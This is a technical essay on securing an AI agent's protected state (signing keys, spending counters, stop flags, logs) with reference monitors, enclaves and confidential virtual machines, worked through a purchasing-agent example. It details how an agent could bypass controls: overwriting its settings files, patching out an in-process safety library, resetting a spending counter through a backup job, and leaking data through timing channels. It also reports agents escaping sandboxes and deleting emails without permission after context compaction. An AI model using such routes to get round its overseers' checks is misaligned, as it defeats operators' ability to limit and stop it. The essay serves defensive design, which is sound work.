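# Keeping an AI system's protected state out of the AI workload's reach: enclaves, confidential virtual machines, security modules and capability hardware

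## The AI workload and the state to be protected

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or paying invoices, and then carries them out. Its operators limit what it can do by writing permission rules, setting spending limits and issuing credentials. They also keep a log and want a way to stop the agent. All of these controls are data on a computer. If the agent can change that data, the controls work only as long as the agent leaves them alone.

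Several mechanisms can put data beyond a program's reach. An operating system separates programs from one another. A hardware security module is a separate, tamper-resistant computer that holds keys and performs operations with them on request. An enclave is a region of a program's memory that the processor shields even from the operating system, and a confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer in the same way. Capability hardware gives programs unforgeable references in place of ordinary memory addresses. Most of these mechanisms are older than language-model agents, and their designers had different attackers in mind, so it takes some work to tell which of them keeps an agent away from the limits set on it.

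### The parts of a deployed agent

The AI workload centres on the model weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens (word fragments) to probabilities for the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. The weights do nothing until an inference server loads them into memory. The server takes in text and returns text, and it often belongs to a different company from the one that runs the agent.

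The agent program, which engineers also call the harness, lets this text generator act. It assembles the prompt, which is all the text sent to the model, including the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents and the results of earlier steps. It sends the prompt to the inference server, looks for a tool call in the reply, executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and repeats the process. A tool is any function made available to the model, such as a web search, a command shell or a payment form. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that the model only proposes an action, while the harness validates, dispatches or rejects it. They also place permission gates, budget control and audit traces in the harness.

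That placement is convenient but risky, because tools usually run with the harness's own rights. If one tool is a command shell, model output can overwrite any file that the harness can overwrite, including the rule file and the log. Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents, each in its most permissive mode, could rewrite their own settings files.

So the harness belongs on the untrusted side. From here on, "AI workload" means the running model together with the agent program, its tools and any subprocesses that act on the model's output. We assume that all of it may be hostile. This assumption doesn't depend on the model's goals, because a sentence planted in a web page by a stranger or a bug in a tool can have the same effect as a hostile model.

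*AGATE* (2026), a proposed runtime defence for agents, splits a deployment into the model's context, the harness, and the host's assets (files, credentials, processes and outside destinations). It assesses security by changes to the assets. This seems right, because alarming text from a model does no harm if no file, key or bank balance is changed or moved as a result. Protected state is the part of those assets that the workload must not change, and in some cases must not read: rules, credentials, counters, stop flags and logs.

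### Terms from operating systems and cryptography

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and allocates processor time, memory and devices. A process must make a system call to the kernel for anything beyond its own memory, such as opening a file or contacting the network. The processor enforces this with privilege levels. Kernel code runs at a high level, while ordinary processes run at a low one, where the processor blocks any instruction that would reconfigure memory or control a device directly.

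Virtual memory isolates processes from one another. On each memory access, the processor uses a page table to translate the program's address into a physical location. The table lists the physical location of each page (a block of memory, typically 4 kilobytes) and the permissions to read, write or execute it. A process cannot address memory that is missing from its table. But the kernel writes the tables, so it can access all memory.

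Just as a kernel separates processes, a hypervisor separates virtual machines, each with its own kernel, using a second set of page tables. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. The host means the operating system, hypervisor and administrators of the machine that runs the workload. A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust all of them.

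Page tables don't protect data on a disk or a network cable, so cryptography is used there instead. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes encryption as scrambling readable plaintext into ciphertext that only the holder of a secret key can unscramble. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a sound hash function, so a well-guarded 32-byte fingerprint can be used to check whether an enormous file in unguarded storage has changed. A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The private key produces the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that it fits this exact message. The check shows which private key produced the signature, but not who asked for it or why.

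The trusted computing base (TCB) of a guarantee is all the hardware and software whose failure would break it. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee depends on it. A small TCB is easier to inspect, which is one argument for hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, points out that software and firmware have a larger attack surface and are relatively easy to modify. It adds that the hardware's own code base has to be small. Parts of the TCB are also easy to miss. *AGATE* lists its decision code, approval records and evidence store, and then has to add the host components that intercept tool calls and guard the policy files.

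### A purchasing agent

Take a small company that lets an agent buy its supplies. Employees send requests, and the agent reads suppliers' catalogues and places orders. The company's bank pays out on any instruction that carries a valid signature from the company's key. Around the agent the company keeps five things:

- the signing key;
- a limit of 500 euros a day;
- a list of approved payees;
- a stop flag, a single stored value that an employee can set to halt all payments;
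- a log of every request and its outcome.

Enforcing the limit requires a sixth item, a counter of the money already spent today. A monitor sits between the agent and the key. It checks each request against the rules, and only it can carry the request out. Suppose the agent asks to pay an approved stationer 120 euros. The monitor reads the stop flag, finds the stationer on the list and reads the counter. If the counter is at 350 euros, the new total would be 470, so the monitor stores that total, writes the log entry and signs the payment. If the counter is at 400, the new total would be 520, which exceeds the limit, so the monitor rejects the request.

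People are building systems close to this example. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs "mandates" that fix what the agent can buy and from whom. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, discusses mandate fields for the maximum amount and the allowed payees. According to *ActWithin* (2026), in AP2's autonomous mode the user approves constraints in advance and binds the agent's key to them, and the implementation guidance calls for deterministic checks (fixed code, no language model) around that key. *Provable Authority* (2026) works through the example of a corporate payment agent with limits of 5,000 and 25,000 dollars. The agent never gets unrestricted access to the bank account. For a 3,800-dollar invoice, a ledger reserves the amount, and a gateway then issues a one-time authorisation for that transaction alone.

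The reservation stops simultaneous requests from exceeding the limit together. Suppose the counter is at 400 euros and the purchasing agent submits two requests for 90 euros at the same moment. If the monitor reads the counter for both requests before updating it, both pass and the day's spending reaches 580 euros. Checking each payment separately, without a running total, is even worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, observes that a series of individually valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Because the limit is daily, the monitor also needs a clock that the workload cannot set. Otherwise the workload could reset the counter to zero by supplying a false date.

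### Four guarantees that come apart

Confidentiality means nobody learns the data without permission. Integrity means nobody changes the data without permission, or that any such change is detected. Freshness means the reader gets the latest version, not an old copy that someone put back. Availability means the data and the service that depends on it are there when needed.

Encryption and signatures alone do not settle all of the first three. Suppose the monitor keeps its counter in an encrypted, signed file on an ordinary disk. The host cannot read or forge the file, but it can copy it in the morning, when the counter is at zero, and put the copy back whenever the total nears 500 euros. The old file still decrypts and its signature is still valid. After *k* such restorations, the agent can have spent up to 500 × (*k* + 1) euros in a day, even though every payment passed the check.

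No mechanism inside the machine can guarantee availability, because whoever controls the power switch can always turn the machine off. The designer can still choose how the system fails. If the monitor signs nothing when it cannot read the counter, the company gets its paper late but does not lose its money.

### Three kinds of protected state

How much of this a boundary can deliver depends on what the workload legitimately needs to do with the data.

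The workload never needs direct access to the rules, the counter, the stop flag or the log. This state can be completely separated from the workload, with no path for the workload to write to it, because no legitimate task requires one. The agent may plan better if it knows that 30 euros remain today, but the monitor can give it a copy of that figure, and tampering with the copy does not change the protected value.

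The signing key is harder to protect because the workload must use it, though it need not hold it. A boundary can keep the key secret, which matters because a thief who copies it can sign from anywhere until the bank cancels it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that a model cannot leak a credential it never sees. But secrecy does not limit how the key is used. If the component holding the key signs whatever the agent submits, a hijacked agent can empty the account without ever seeing the key.

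The limit must therefore be enforced where the signing happens and included in the signed message. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) compares AP2 mandates with crypto wallet signatures and finds that enforcement of any constraint missing from the signed data depends on whoever holds the signature. If the purchasing agent's monitor approves 120 euros to the stationer but signs a message that leaves the payee blank, whoever holds the signature can send the money to someone who isn't on the payee list.

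The workload must compute on some of the protected state, chiefly the weights and the user's prompt. This data ordinarily has to be readable in memory while the model runs, so no boundary can hide it from the code that does the computing. A boundary can still hide it from others, such as the cloud provider or another customer on the same machine, and it can make the weights read-only. Whether a prompt stays confidential then depends mostly on the workload's outbound channels. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a simulation-based study of defences for agents, suggests closing all of these channels once an agent has read confidential data. That would be awkward for a purchasing agent, which has to contact suppliers.

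A system's designers can move an item from one of these groups to another. An access key pasted into the prompt is data that the model computes on, so it can't be kept from the model. If a monitor holds the key instead, the workload can use the key without holding it. Similarly, if the inference server runs on a separate machine, the agent program and its tools receive answers computed from the weights but not the weights themselves.

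For the purchasing agent the needs come out as follows.

| Item | What the workload does with it | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Uses it, never holds it | Essential | Essential | A cancelled key must not return | No key, no payments |
| Daily limit and payee list | Nothing | Minor | Essential | An old list may contain a dropped supplier | Unreadable rules mean refusal |
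| Spending counter | Nothing | Minor | Essential | Essential | An unreadable counter means refusal |
| Stop flag | Nothing | None | Essential | An old value would undo a stop | Staff must always be able to set it; unreadable counts as set |
| Log | Nothing; the monitor writes it | Some, for business reasons | Essential; entries only added | A shortened old copy hides payments | If the monitor cannot write, it does not sign |

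The stop flag is one bit and contains no secret, but an employee needs a way to set it without going through the agent.

### Why an instruction in the prompt protects none of it

The simplest design has no monitor. The operator writes into the prompt that the agent must spend no more than 500 euros a day, pay only the listed suppliers and never reveal the key. A well-behaved model will mostly comply, but compliance can't be guaranteed because the model receives these rules in the same stream of text as the supplier's catalogue. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Orders hidden in a catalogue page can therefore influence the model roughly as much as the operator's rules. David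 C expects that developers may never fully fix this, and advises deterministic safeguards outside the model.

Confidentiality is the first property to be lost. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tried to extract a secret string from 363 models instructed to guard it. They succeeded at least once with 296 of them, and a single leak is enough to compromise a signing key.

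A rule in the prompt also lacks integrity, since later text can override it. Li and colleagues apply the classic tests for a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, and find that prompt rules fail all of them.

The rule can also disappear without an attacker. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, many systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but delete none until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction is only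 part of the problem.

Summaries appear to lose fewer constraints in real sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found that summaries kept about 81% of the users' constraints. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A payee list is an instruction about what not to do. Wang and colleagues' remedy, which stores constraints separately and appends them to the summary, kept over 90% of them. That rate is decent for users' preferences but too low for a spending limit.

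A prompt has no real equivalent of the counter or the stop flag. If a running total is kept in the prompt, the model has to carry it forward correctly through every step, and a "stop" message works only if the model reads it and complies.

Prompt rules are still useful because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the monitor. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* bases the case for a guardrail on the model being unlikely to obey an attacker, and the case for a monitor on the limited set of actions it permits, whatever the model does. The purchasing agent's limit is 500 euros a day to suppliers on the list. A hijacked agent can still spend that much every day on unwanted toner until someone reads the log and sets the flag.

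## What makes an enforcement boundary non-bypassable

The purchasing agent's limit of 500 euros a day holds only if every payment goes through the monitor and only the monitor can change the figures it relies on. Engineers first worked out the requirements for such a monitor on time-shared computers, where the suspected attacker was another user.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of an expert panel, which assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the operating system. Guards and encrypted lines are no use against such a user, so the defence has to lie in whatever controls how programs execute.

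The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorised references. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and entries such as "read" or "execute". Anderson sets three conditions for a mechanism that implements the monitor. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

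Tampering with the security mechanism would make every check worthless. If the system suspends checking for some programs, they become part of the mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. If the mechanism is too large to examine completely, nobody has grounds for certifying it.

Anderson applies the conditions to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. But for input and output, the program called the GCOS supervisor, which mostly ran with that register's check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. The supervisor could not qualify as the monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

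The concept takes some things for granted. Anderson lists reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and hardware that works properly.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement that the check always be invoked into a general design principle, complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers easily forget. It also needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder distrust reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. For example, if a monitor stores a stationer's approval for an hour, it will keep paying the stationer until the hour is up, even if the company dropped them ten minutes ago.

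Designers of high-assurance systems later used the acronym NEAT, which stands for non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. It splits one of Anderson's conditions in two. "Non-bypassable" means that no path may lead around the monitor, and "always invoked" means that the monitor must check every request that reaches it, including later requests in the same session.

### A definition

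The machine's state has three parts: *w*, the workload's own memory and files; *p*, the protected state, which includes the monitor's code and working memory; and *e*, the protected effects so far, such as the payment orders that have reached the bank. At each step, some component turns (*w*, *p*, *e*) into (*w′*, *p′*, *e′*). That component may be the workload, the monitor, a backup program or an employee at a keyboard. An attacker class is a set of programs that the workload might be running, together with whatever powers those programs have on the machine.

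A monitor is non-bypassable for an attacker class if, for every program in the class and every step of every execution the machine can reach while running it:

> if *p′* ≠ *p* or *e′* ≠ *e*, then the monitor took that step and its rules allowed it.

Tamper-resistance follows from this definition, because a program that rewrites the monitor's code changes *p* without permission. The definition doesn't require the monitor to be small, but a monitor of 300,000 instructions might satisfy it without anyone being able to show that it does.

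The property is hard to test because it must hold for every program. Anderson describes "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, and notes that if a team fails, the system's security is still unknown. No team was known to have failed at the time. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the proof must anticipate every threat.

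The definition also applies to people. An employee who sets the stop flag changes *p*, so that command must also go through the monitor, using an interface the workload can't use.

The definition is otherwise easy to meet. A monitor that refuses every request meets it, and so does one that the workload has crashed, as long as no payment leaves and no protected value changes while the monitor is down. The definition also doesn't restrict what the workload can read. To keep the signing key secret, the company needs a further guarantee that nothing the workload can observe depends on the key, except the signatures the monitor releases.

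### The same property as a graph

A designer can check much of this by drawing the system as a graph. Each component, file, key and outside service is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever the first can change the second or make it act. The designer then deletes the monitor with all its arrows and follows the remaining arrows from the workload. If they still lead to protected state or a protected effect, the workload can bypass the monitor. A computer can run this test in time proportional to the size of the graph.

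The graph version is slightly less strict than the definition because it allows a maintenance job to change the counter on its own schedule, as long as the workload cannot influence the job. It also does not cover how the monitor decides.

Suppose the purchasing agent's company has the following arrows.

| From | To | What the arrow stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Monitor | Submits payment requests |
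| Monitor | Spending counter | Records each payment |
| Monitor | Signing key | Signs approved payments |
| Signing key | Bank | The bank pays on a valid signature |
| Agent program | Command shell | Runs commands |
| Command shell | Shared folder | Saves files |
| Shared folder | Backup job | The job reads its settings there |
| Backup job | Spending counter | Restores files from any earlier time |

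The agent program can reach the key and the bank only through the monitor, and the monitor's check may be flawless. But the workload can still reach the counter through the shell, the shared folder and the backup job. It writes a line into the job's settings that restores this morning's counter, and the monitor then reads zero and correctly approves another 500 euros. Moving the job's settings to a folder that the workload cannot write to would prevent this. A stricter spending rule would not, because the monitor would still apply it to a false total.

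Arrows can also appear while the system runs. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Checking whether he has access now isn't enough, because he may be able to change the list of people with access, or change who can change that list, and so on. A graph of current permissions that omits the power to change them can pass the deletion test and still be wrong.

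### Neighbouring properties

A non-bypassable monitor needs partial isolation, with a single channel through which the agent can submit requests. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as separation into compartments between which no information or control can flow, so a completely isolated agent could not even submit a payment request. A sandbox also isolates the agent, but if the company leaves the bank key inside it, the agent can pay anyone even when the sandbox works as designed.

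The confinement problem, which Lampson posed in 1973, is how a customer can let a borrowed program use private data and be sure that the program can't pass the data on. A monitor can control every payment and still not prevent such leaks. For example, the purchasing agent could encode a confidential price in the timing of permitted orders. Covert channels of this kind are also a problem for enclaves.

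Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981. Its only job is to make one computer behave like several separate machines connected by known communication lines. In terms of the graph, it guarantees that the only arrows are the ones the designer drew. It does not enforce payment rules, so those go into a monitor running in one of the compartments.

Tamper-evidence means someone can detect a change afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief gets the papers but the owner finds the damage. They also warn that a clever attacker can undo logical damage and erase stored records of the tampering. Reliable detection may be enough for a log, but it comes too late for the spending counter because the money is already gone.

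The definition does not require the rules to be sensible. If the company's list of approved payees includes a fraudster, a non-bypassable monitor will still allow payments to that fraudster.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that cannot be bypassed can enforce only some kinds of policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider characterised the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program before a forbidden one. Basin and co-authors (2012) summarise the result as showing that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite step and no later step can repair it.

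The daily limit is a safety property. Schneider describes such policies with automata, machines that move from state to state as actions occur. For the limit, the state is the total *t* spent today. A payment of *a* euros moves the automaton to *t* + *a* if that sum is at most 500. Otherwise the automaton has no valid move, and the monitor halts the agent. The payee list and the stop flag can be described in the same way.

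Halting the agent can't enforce the rule "Every approved order is eventually paid". The rule is never definitely broken, because the payment might still come, and halting the agent would prevent it.

Monitors that can hold back actions and insert others can enforce every safety property and some other rules too. Suppose the company wants a payment and its delivery booking to happen together or not at all. This rule isn't a safety property, because an execution that contains only the payment breaks it, but a later booking repairs the violation. A monitor that can only watch and halt would have to forbid the payment or allow it with no guarantee that the booking will follow. A monitor that carries out actions itself can hold the payment until the agent submits the booking and then execute both.

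Basin and co-authors refine Schneider's setting by separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The purchasing agent's monitor can block a payment, but it can only observe the passage of time. If a rule requires staff to review every order within a day, the monitor can report a missed deadline but cannot prevent it.

Some policies cannot be judged from a single execution. The best known is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. *Enforceable Security Policies* explains that an execution cannot satisfy this kind of information flow policy in isolation. Suppose the agent reads a confidential price and then orders four boxes of paper. To find out whether the order reveals the price, an analyst has to know what the agent would have ordered had the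 price been different. A monitor can enforce only a cruder substitute, such as closing the agent's outbound channels once it has read confidential data.

All of this assumes that the monitor observes every relevant action. Non-bypassability is itself a safety property, since a bypass happens at a definite step, but the monitor cannot enforce it through observation because it does not observe that step. The substrate, meaning the hardware or operating-system mechanism beneath the monitor, has to make such steps impossible.

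### Why the monitor has to sit outside the model

The usual conclusion for agents is that the monitor must be outside the model. The argument has four premises.

1. Nobody can rule out that some text will make the model propose a forbidden action.
2. The agent program and its tools carry out the model's proposals with their own rights.
3. A program can skip, replace or overrule any check that sits in memory it can write to.
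4. A monitor is non-bypassable only if no program in the attacker class can do any of this.

The monitor's code, rules and credentials must therefore be where the workload cannot write, and the monitor must hold the only means of producing the protected effect. Putting a permission check outside the model is not enough, because a check in the agent program is still inside the workload.

Rejecting the first premise would require a proof that the model obeys the rule on every possible input, and nobody has one for a large language model. Such a proof still wouldn't protect a monitor inside the workload, because a bug in a tool could overwrite the check even if the model obeys the rule.

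Code can easily overrule a check that runs in its own process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows three ways to defeat a safety library that an agent imports into its own Python process, none of which exploits a flaw in the library. The agent's code can leave out the import, replace the library's checking function with one that approves everything, or change the returned verdict from "refused" to "allowed" before the next line reads it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in leading products. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for instance, runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents, and Microsoft describes it as application-level governance.

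The serious objection to moving the monitor is that an attacker can still influence it through the requests the workload writes. Zou and colleagues point out that an injected instruction inside a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. Likewise, a system-call check won't flag an agent for writing a file using content from a poisoned memory. If the purchasing agent's monitor requires a business reason and checks whether it sounds plausible, a hijacked agent will supply one that does.

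The damage this does depends on what the monitor takes from the request. If the request contains only an amount and a payee number, and the monitor compares them with its own counter and list, the workload has very little room to influence the decision. A bug in the code that reads the request could still let the workload take over the monitor, which is another reason to keep the request format and the monitor small. Rules that depend on the meaning of a request remain open to manipulation. A second language model used as the monitor can be isolated from the workload and still be manipulated into a bad decision, and it is far too large for Anderson's kind of analysis.

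*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires a mathematical proof with each untrusted request. The parties write down precise conditions that must always hold, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros, and the agent must prove that each tool call preserves them. A component called the Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove and runs the call only if the proof is correct, which it cannot be if the statement is false.

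In their example, a malicious email tells the agent to send a passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock refuses because the recipient isn't the approved consulate, without detecting the injection. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent and every sequence of requests, which matches the "every program" in the definition. The guarantee assumes that the Airlock isolates the agent and that the formal descriptions of the tools are accurate.

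One clause of the same contract does depend on interpreting meaning, because it requires hotels to have a rating of at least seven. A fixed language model assigns the ratings from photos and reviews, and its rating counts as the truth. The agent cannot ask the model again for a better rating, but misleading reviews could presumably still earn a bad hotel an eight.

### Counting the paths in a working system

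Son's remedy is a gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, his experimental operating system. The gateway checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents run in a WebAssembly sandbox, which executes their code without giving it direct access to the machine. Son supports his claim of complete mediation with a test program built to list the paths from agents to the system.

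| Kind of path | Total | Checked by the gateway | No verdict needed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary processes | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no verdict only read descriptive data or touch no governed resource. The six open paths are system calls that store and fetch data, read and write a key-value store, and send and receive messages. An earlier version of the paper claimed 100% mediation across 123 paths. Son withdraws that claim and, until he has closed the six open paths, claims complete mediation only for the sandbox functions and the MCP tools.

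A program that can make those system calls needs only one open path to bypass the gateway, so closing 43 of 59 paths does not make it 73% secure. Son reports that sandboxed code cannot make those calls, so the gateway may be non-bypassable for sandboxed agents but not for native programs. The result for sandboxed agents also depends on a correct compiler for the sandbox, and Son cites past compiler bugs that broke this kind of isolation. He ran the count on his own system with his own tool, and no outside team has attacked the system. Publishing the open paths still makes the claim more useful than the earlier 100%, because readers can see where it does not hold.

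A gateway can check every call and still judge some of them wrongly. The gateway combines fixed rules with a language model that judges whether a call looks dangerous. On Son's test set of 101 calls, it let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. One of the dangerous calls it checked and approved was a command that hid every file in a website's main folder by renaming it. With the fixed rules alone, the gateway let through 27 of the 37 dangerous calls, so these rules were a poor substitute for judgement about open-ended commands. The purchasing agent's limits are easier to check because they are numbers and names.

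*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a rule's meaning from its coverage in a deployment. Its specification, EBL-Core, comes from a security company. It defines when a system may issue a one-time grant for a single action with every parameter fixed. The system must check the action against two levels of policy and current evidence. If a relevant condition changes before the agent uses the grant, the system must refuse or decide again.

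Wu and colleagues tested these rules with a small payment program that kept its grants in memory. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. The purchasing agent needs the same behaviour when two payment requests arrive together.

The EBL-Core paper does not claim that EBL-Core provides complete mediation or non-bypassability. It describes whether every route to a payment passes through the check as a property of the deployment. The installation has to require the grant for the action, tie the use of the grant to the effect, carry out exactly the approved action and exclude every other route. A test suite can show on any developer's computer that the rules behave as specified, but it cannot detect that an old invoicing script on the company's server still contains a copy of the signing key.

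## Threat models and a requirement that names no hardware

Whether an attacker can bypass a monitor depends on the attacker, so a threat model has to state who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and which attacks the designer leaves out. Four attackers matter for an agent's protected state, and some of them can work together.

### Four attackers, and collusion between them

The weakest attacker is a workload confined to its process. It can run any code with the rights of its own account, but the kernel still separates it from other programs. Many software monitors for agents assume this attacker. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents that work through a command line, assumes an adversary who can issue any command and knows the whole policy. It trusts the host's kernel, the system-call tracing layer, a file-system driver and a network proxy, and it excludes kernel exploits.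 Zou and colleagues likewise exclude a compromised host kernel from AgentKernel's threat model.

A workload that exploits a kernel bug gains control of every process on that kernel, including a monitor running under a separate account. In a virtual machine, the workload then controls the guest kernel, but the hypervisor still isolates it from the rest of the computer. In a container, a group of processes that shares the host's kernel, the same exploit gives the workload control of the host. According to an OpenAI report, agents left their sandboxes several times during training in 2026, which *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason for building stronger isolation.

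The host and its administrators can attack from the software layers beneath the workload. The host can read ordinary memory, and it usually supplies a virtual machine's kernel image, clock and network connection. An intruder with a stolen administrator password has the same powers as the administrator, so the threat exists even if every administrator is honest.

Someone with physical access can attach probes, swap chips or carry the machine away. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, notes in a draft threat model that attackers of embedded devices often have this access, and calls the type of adversary a critical difference between such devices and confidential computing. Suppliers of confidential computing differ on which physical attacks they cover. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry paper, includes monitoring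 the wires between chips and plugging hostile devices into ports, but excludes lengthy invasive work such as scraping a chip open. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for confidential AI, includes memory probing. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks. A customer therefore can't tell from the word "confidential" on a data sheet whether the product resists physical probing.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) ranks four adversaries from weakest to strongest: an outsider who plants malicious text, another customer on the same machine, the infrastructure operator and a compromised agent. That ranking doesn't suit a monitor, because the agent and the operator each have powers the other lacks. The agent sees the prompt and writes the payment requests, but it cannot control the hypervisor. The operator controls the hypervisor but, on confidential hardware,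 cannot read the prompt.

An agent and an operator who collude can do things that neither could do alone. Suppose the purchasing agent has read a confidential price inside a confidential virtual machine that has no network connection. The agent cannot send the price out, and the operator cannot read it. But the agent can encode the price as long and short intervals between disk accesses, and the operator can recover it by timing them. The two don't have to agree to this, because one person can control both sides by planting text in a supplier's catalogue to steer the agent and using a stolen administrator password to act as the operator. Abdollahi and colleagues allow for such collusion in Airlock's threat model, though they don't claim to close every timing channel.

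### Which side the boundary protects

Reshetova and Bilbao contrast two threat models in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation. In the older model, the main attacker is an ordinary program, and the kernel relies on the hardware and firmware below it. The confidential computing model adds the threat of a misbehaving host underneath the kernel.

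The addition suits customers who want to rent computers without trusting the company that owns them. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes the goal as making it unviable for a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" to access the data and code inside (a "pwner" is someone who has hacked the machine). The hardware is meant to protect the customer's workload from the host, but when the workload is an AI agent, the possible attacker is the workload itself.

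Suppose the purchasing agent's company rents a confidential virtual machine and puts the agent program, the tools, the monitor, the counter, the payee list and the signing key all inside it. Forough and colleagues sketch a similar single-agent deployment, with the agent, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls inside one boundary. The processor produces an attestation, a signed report of the software the machine has started. The company checks the report and only then sends the key. An administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only ciphertext.

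Then a malicious instruction in a supplier's catalogue hijacks the agent. If the monitor is a library in the agent's own process, the agent can repeatedly set the counter to zero and spend another 500 euros. The processor encrypts the false zero just as it encrypted the true total. A new attestation still looks right, because it identifies the software that the machine started, which is the software the company chose. The machine is still secure against the cloud operator, as the data sheet promises, but it does not protect the counter from the agent.

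Moving the monitor helps more here than buying a better processor.

| Where the monitor runs | Workload confined to its process | Workload that controls its kernel | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process, inside a confidential virtual machine | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Under its own account, in the same confidential virtual machine | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Under its own account, in an ordinary rented virtual machine | Holds | Fails | Fails |
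| On an ordinary computer in the company's office | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The entries apply only to state in memory, and only if each mechanism works as its makers intend. The office computer does best, even without special hardware, because neither the agent nor the cloud operator runs anything on it. But its host is whoever knows its administrator password, so it is a good choice only if the company trusts that person.

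A virtual machine boundary can protect each side from the other. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that infrastructure providers cannot assume a customer's workload is harmless, and its design gives each group of containers its own virtual machine so that they don't share the host's kernel. This protects the host from the agent, but it doesn't protect a counter in the agent's own virtual machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes an adversary who controls the cloud and can also exploit the model's weaknesses, so its design needs a trusted runtime that enforces constraints on every external action, as well as confidential hardware. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system".

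### Seven obligations

A requirement can specify what must be true of the protected state and effects against a named attacker, while leaving the designer free to use a kernel, a chip or a second computer to make it true. The seven obligations below are a working checklist for such a requirement. They are drawn from the sources but are not a standard, and another author could reasonably merge two of them or split one. The list omits Anderson's condition that the monitor be small enough to analyse, because that condition concerns how to show that the obligations hold.

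Each obligation comes with a test. A system that fails the test does not meet the obligation, but passing is little proof that it does, as was true of tests by Anderson's tiger teams.

*Exclusive state* means that only the monitor can write the protected state or read the secrets in it. A tester can check this by logging in with all the attacker's rights and searching for a second copy of the signing key. Programs often receive passwords and keys through environment variables, settings that a program passes on to any program it starts. If one of the agent's tools inherits the signing key this way, the system fails the test, however well the monitor protects its own copy.

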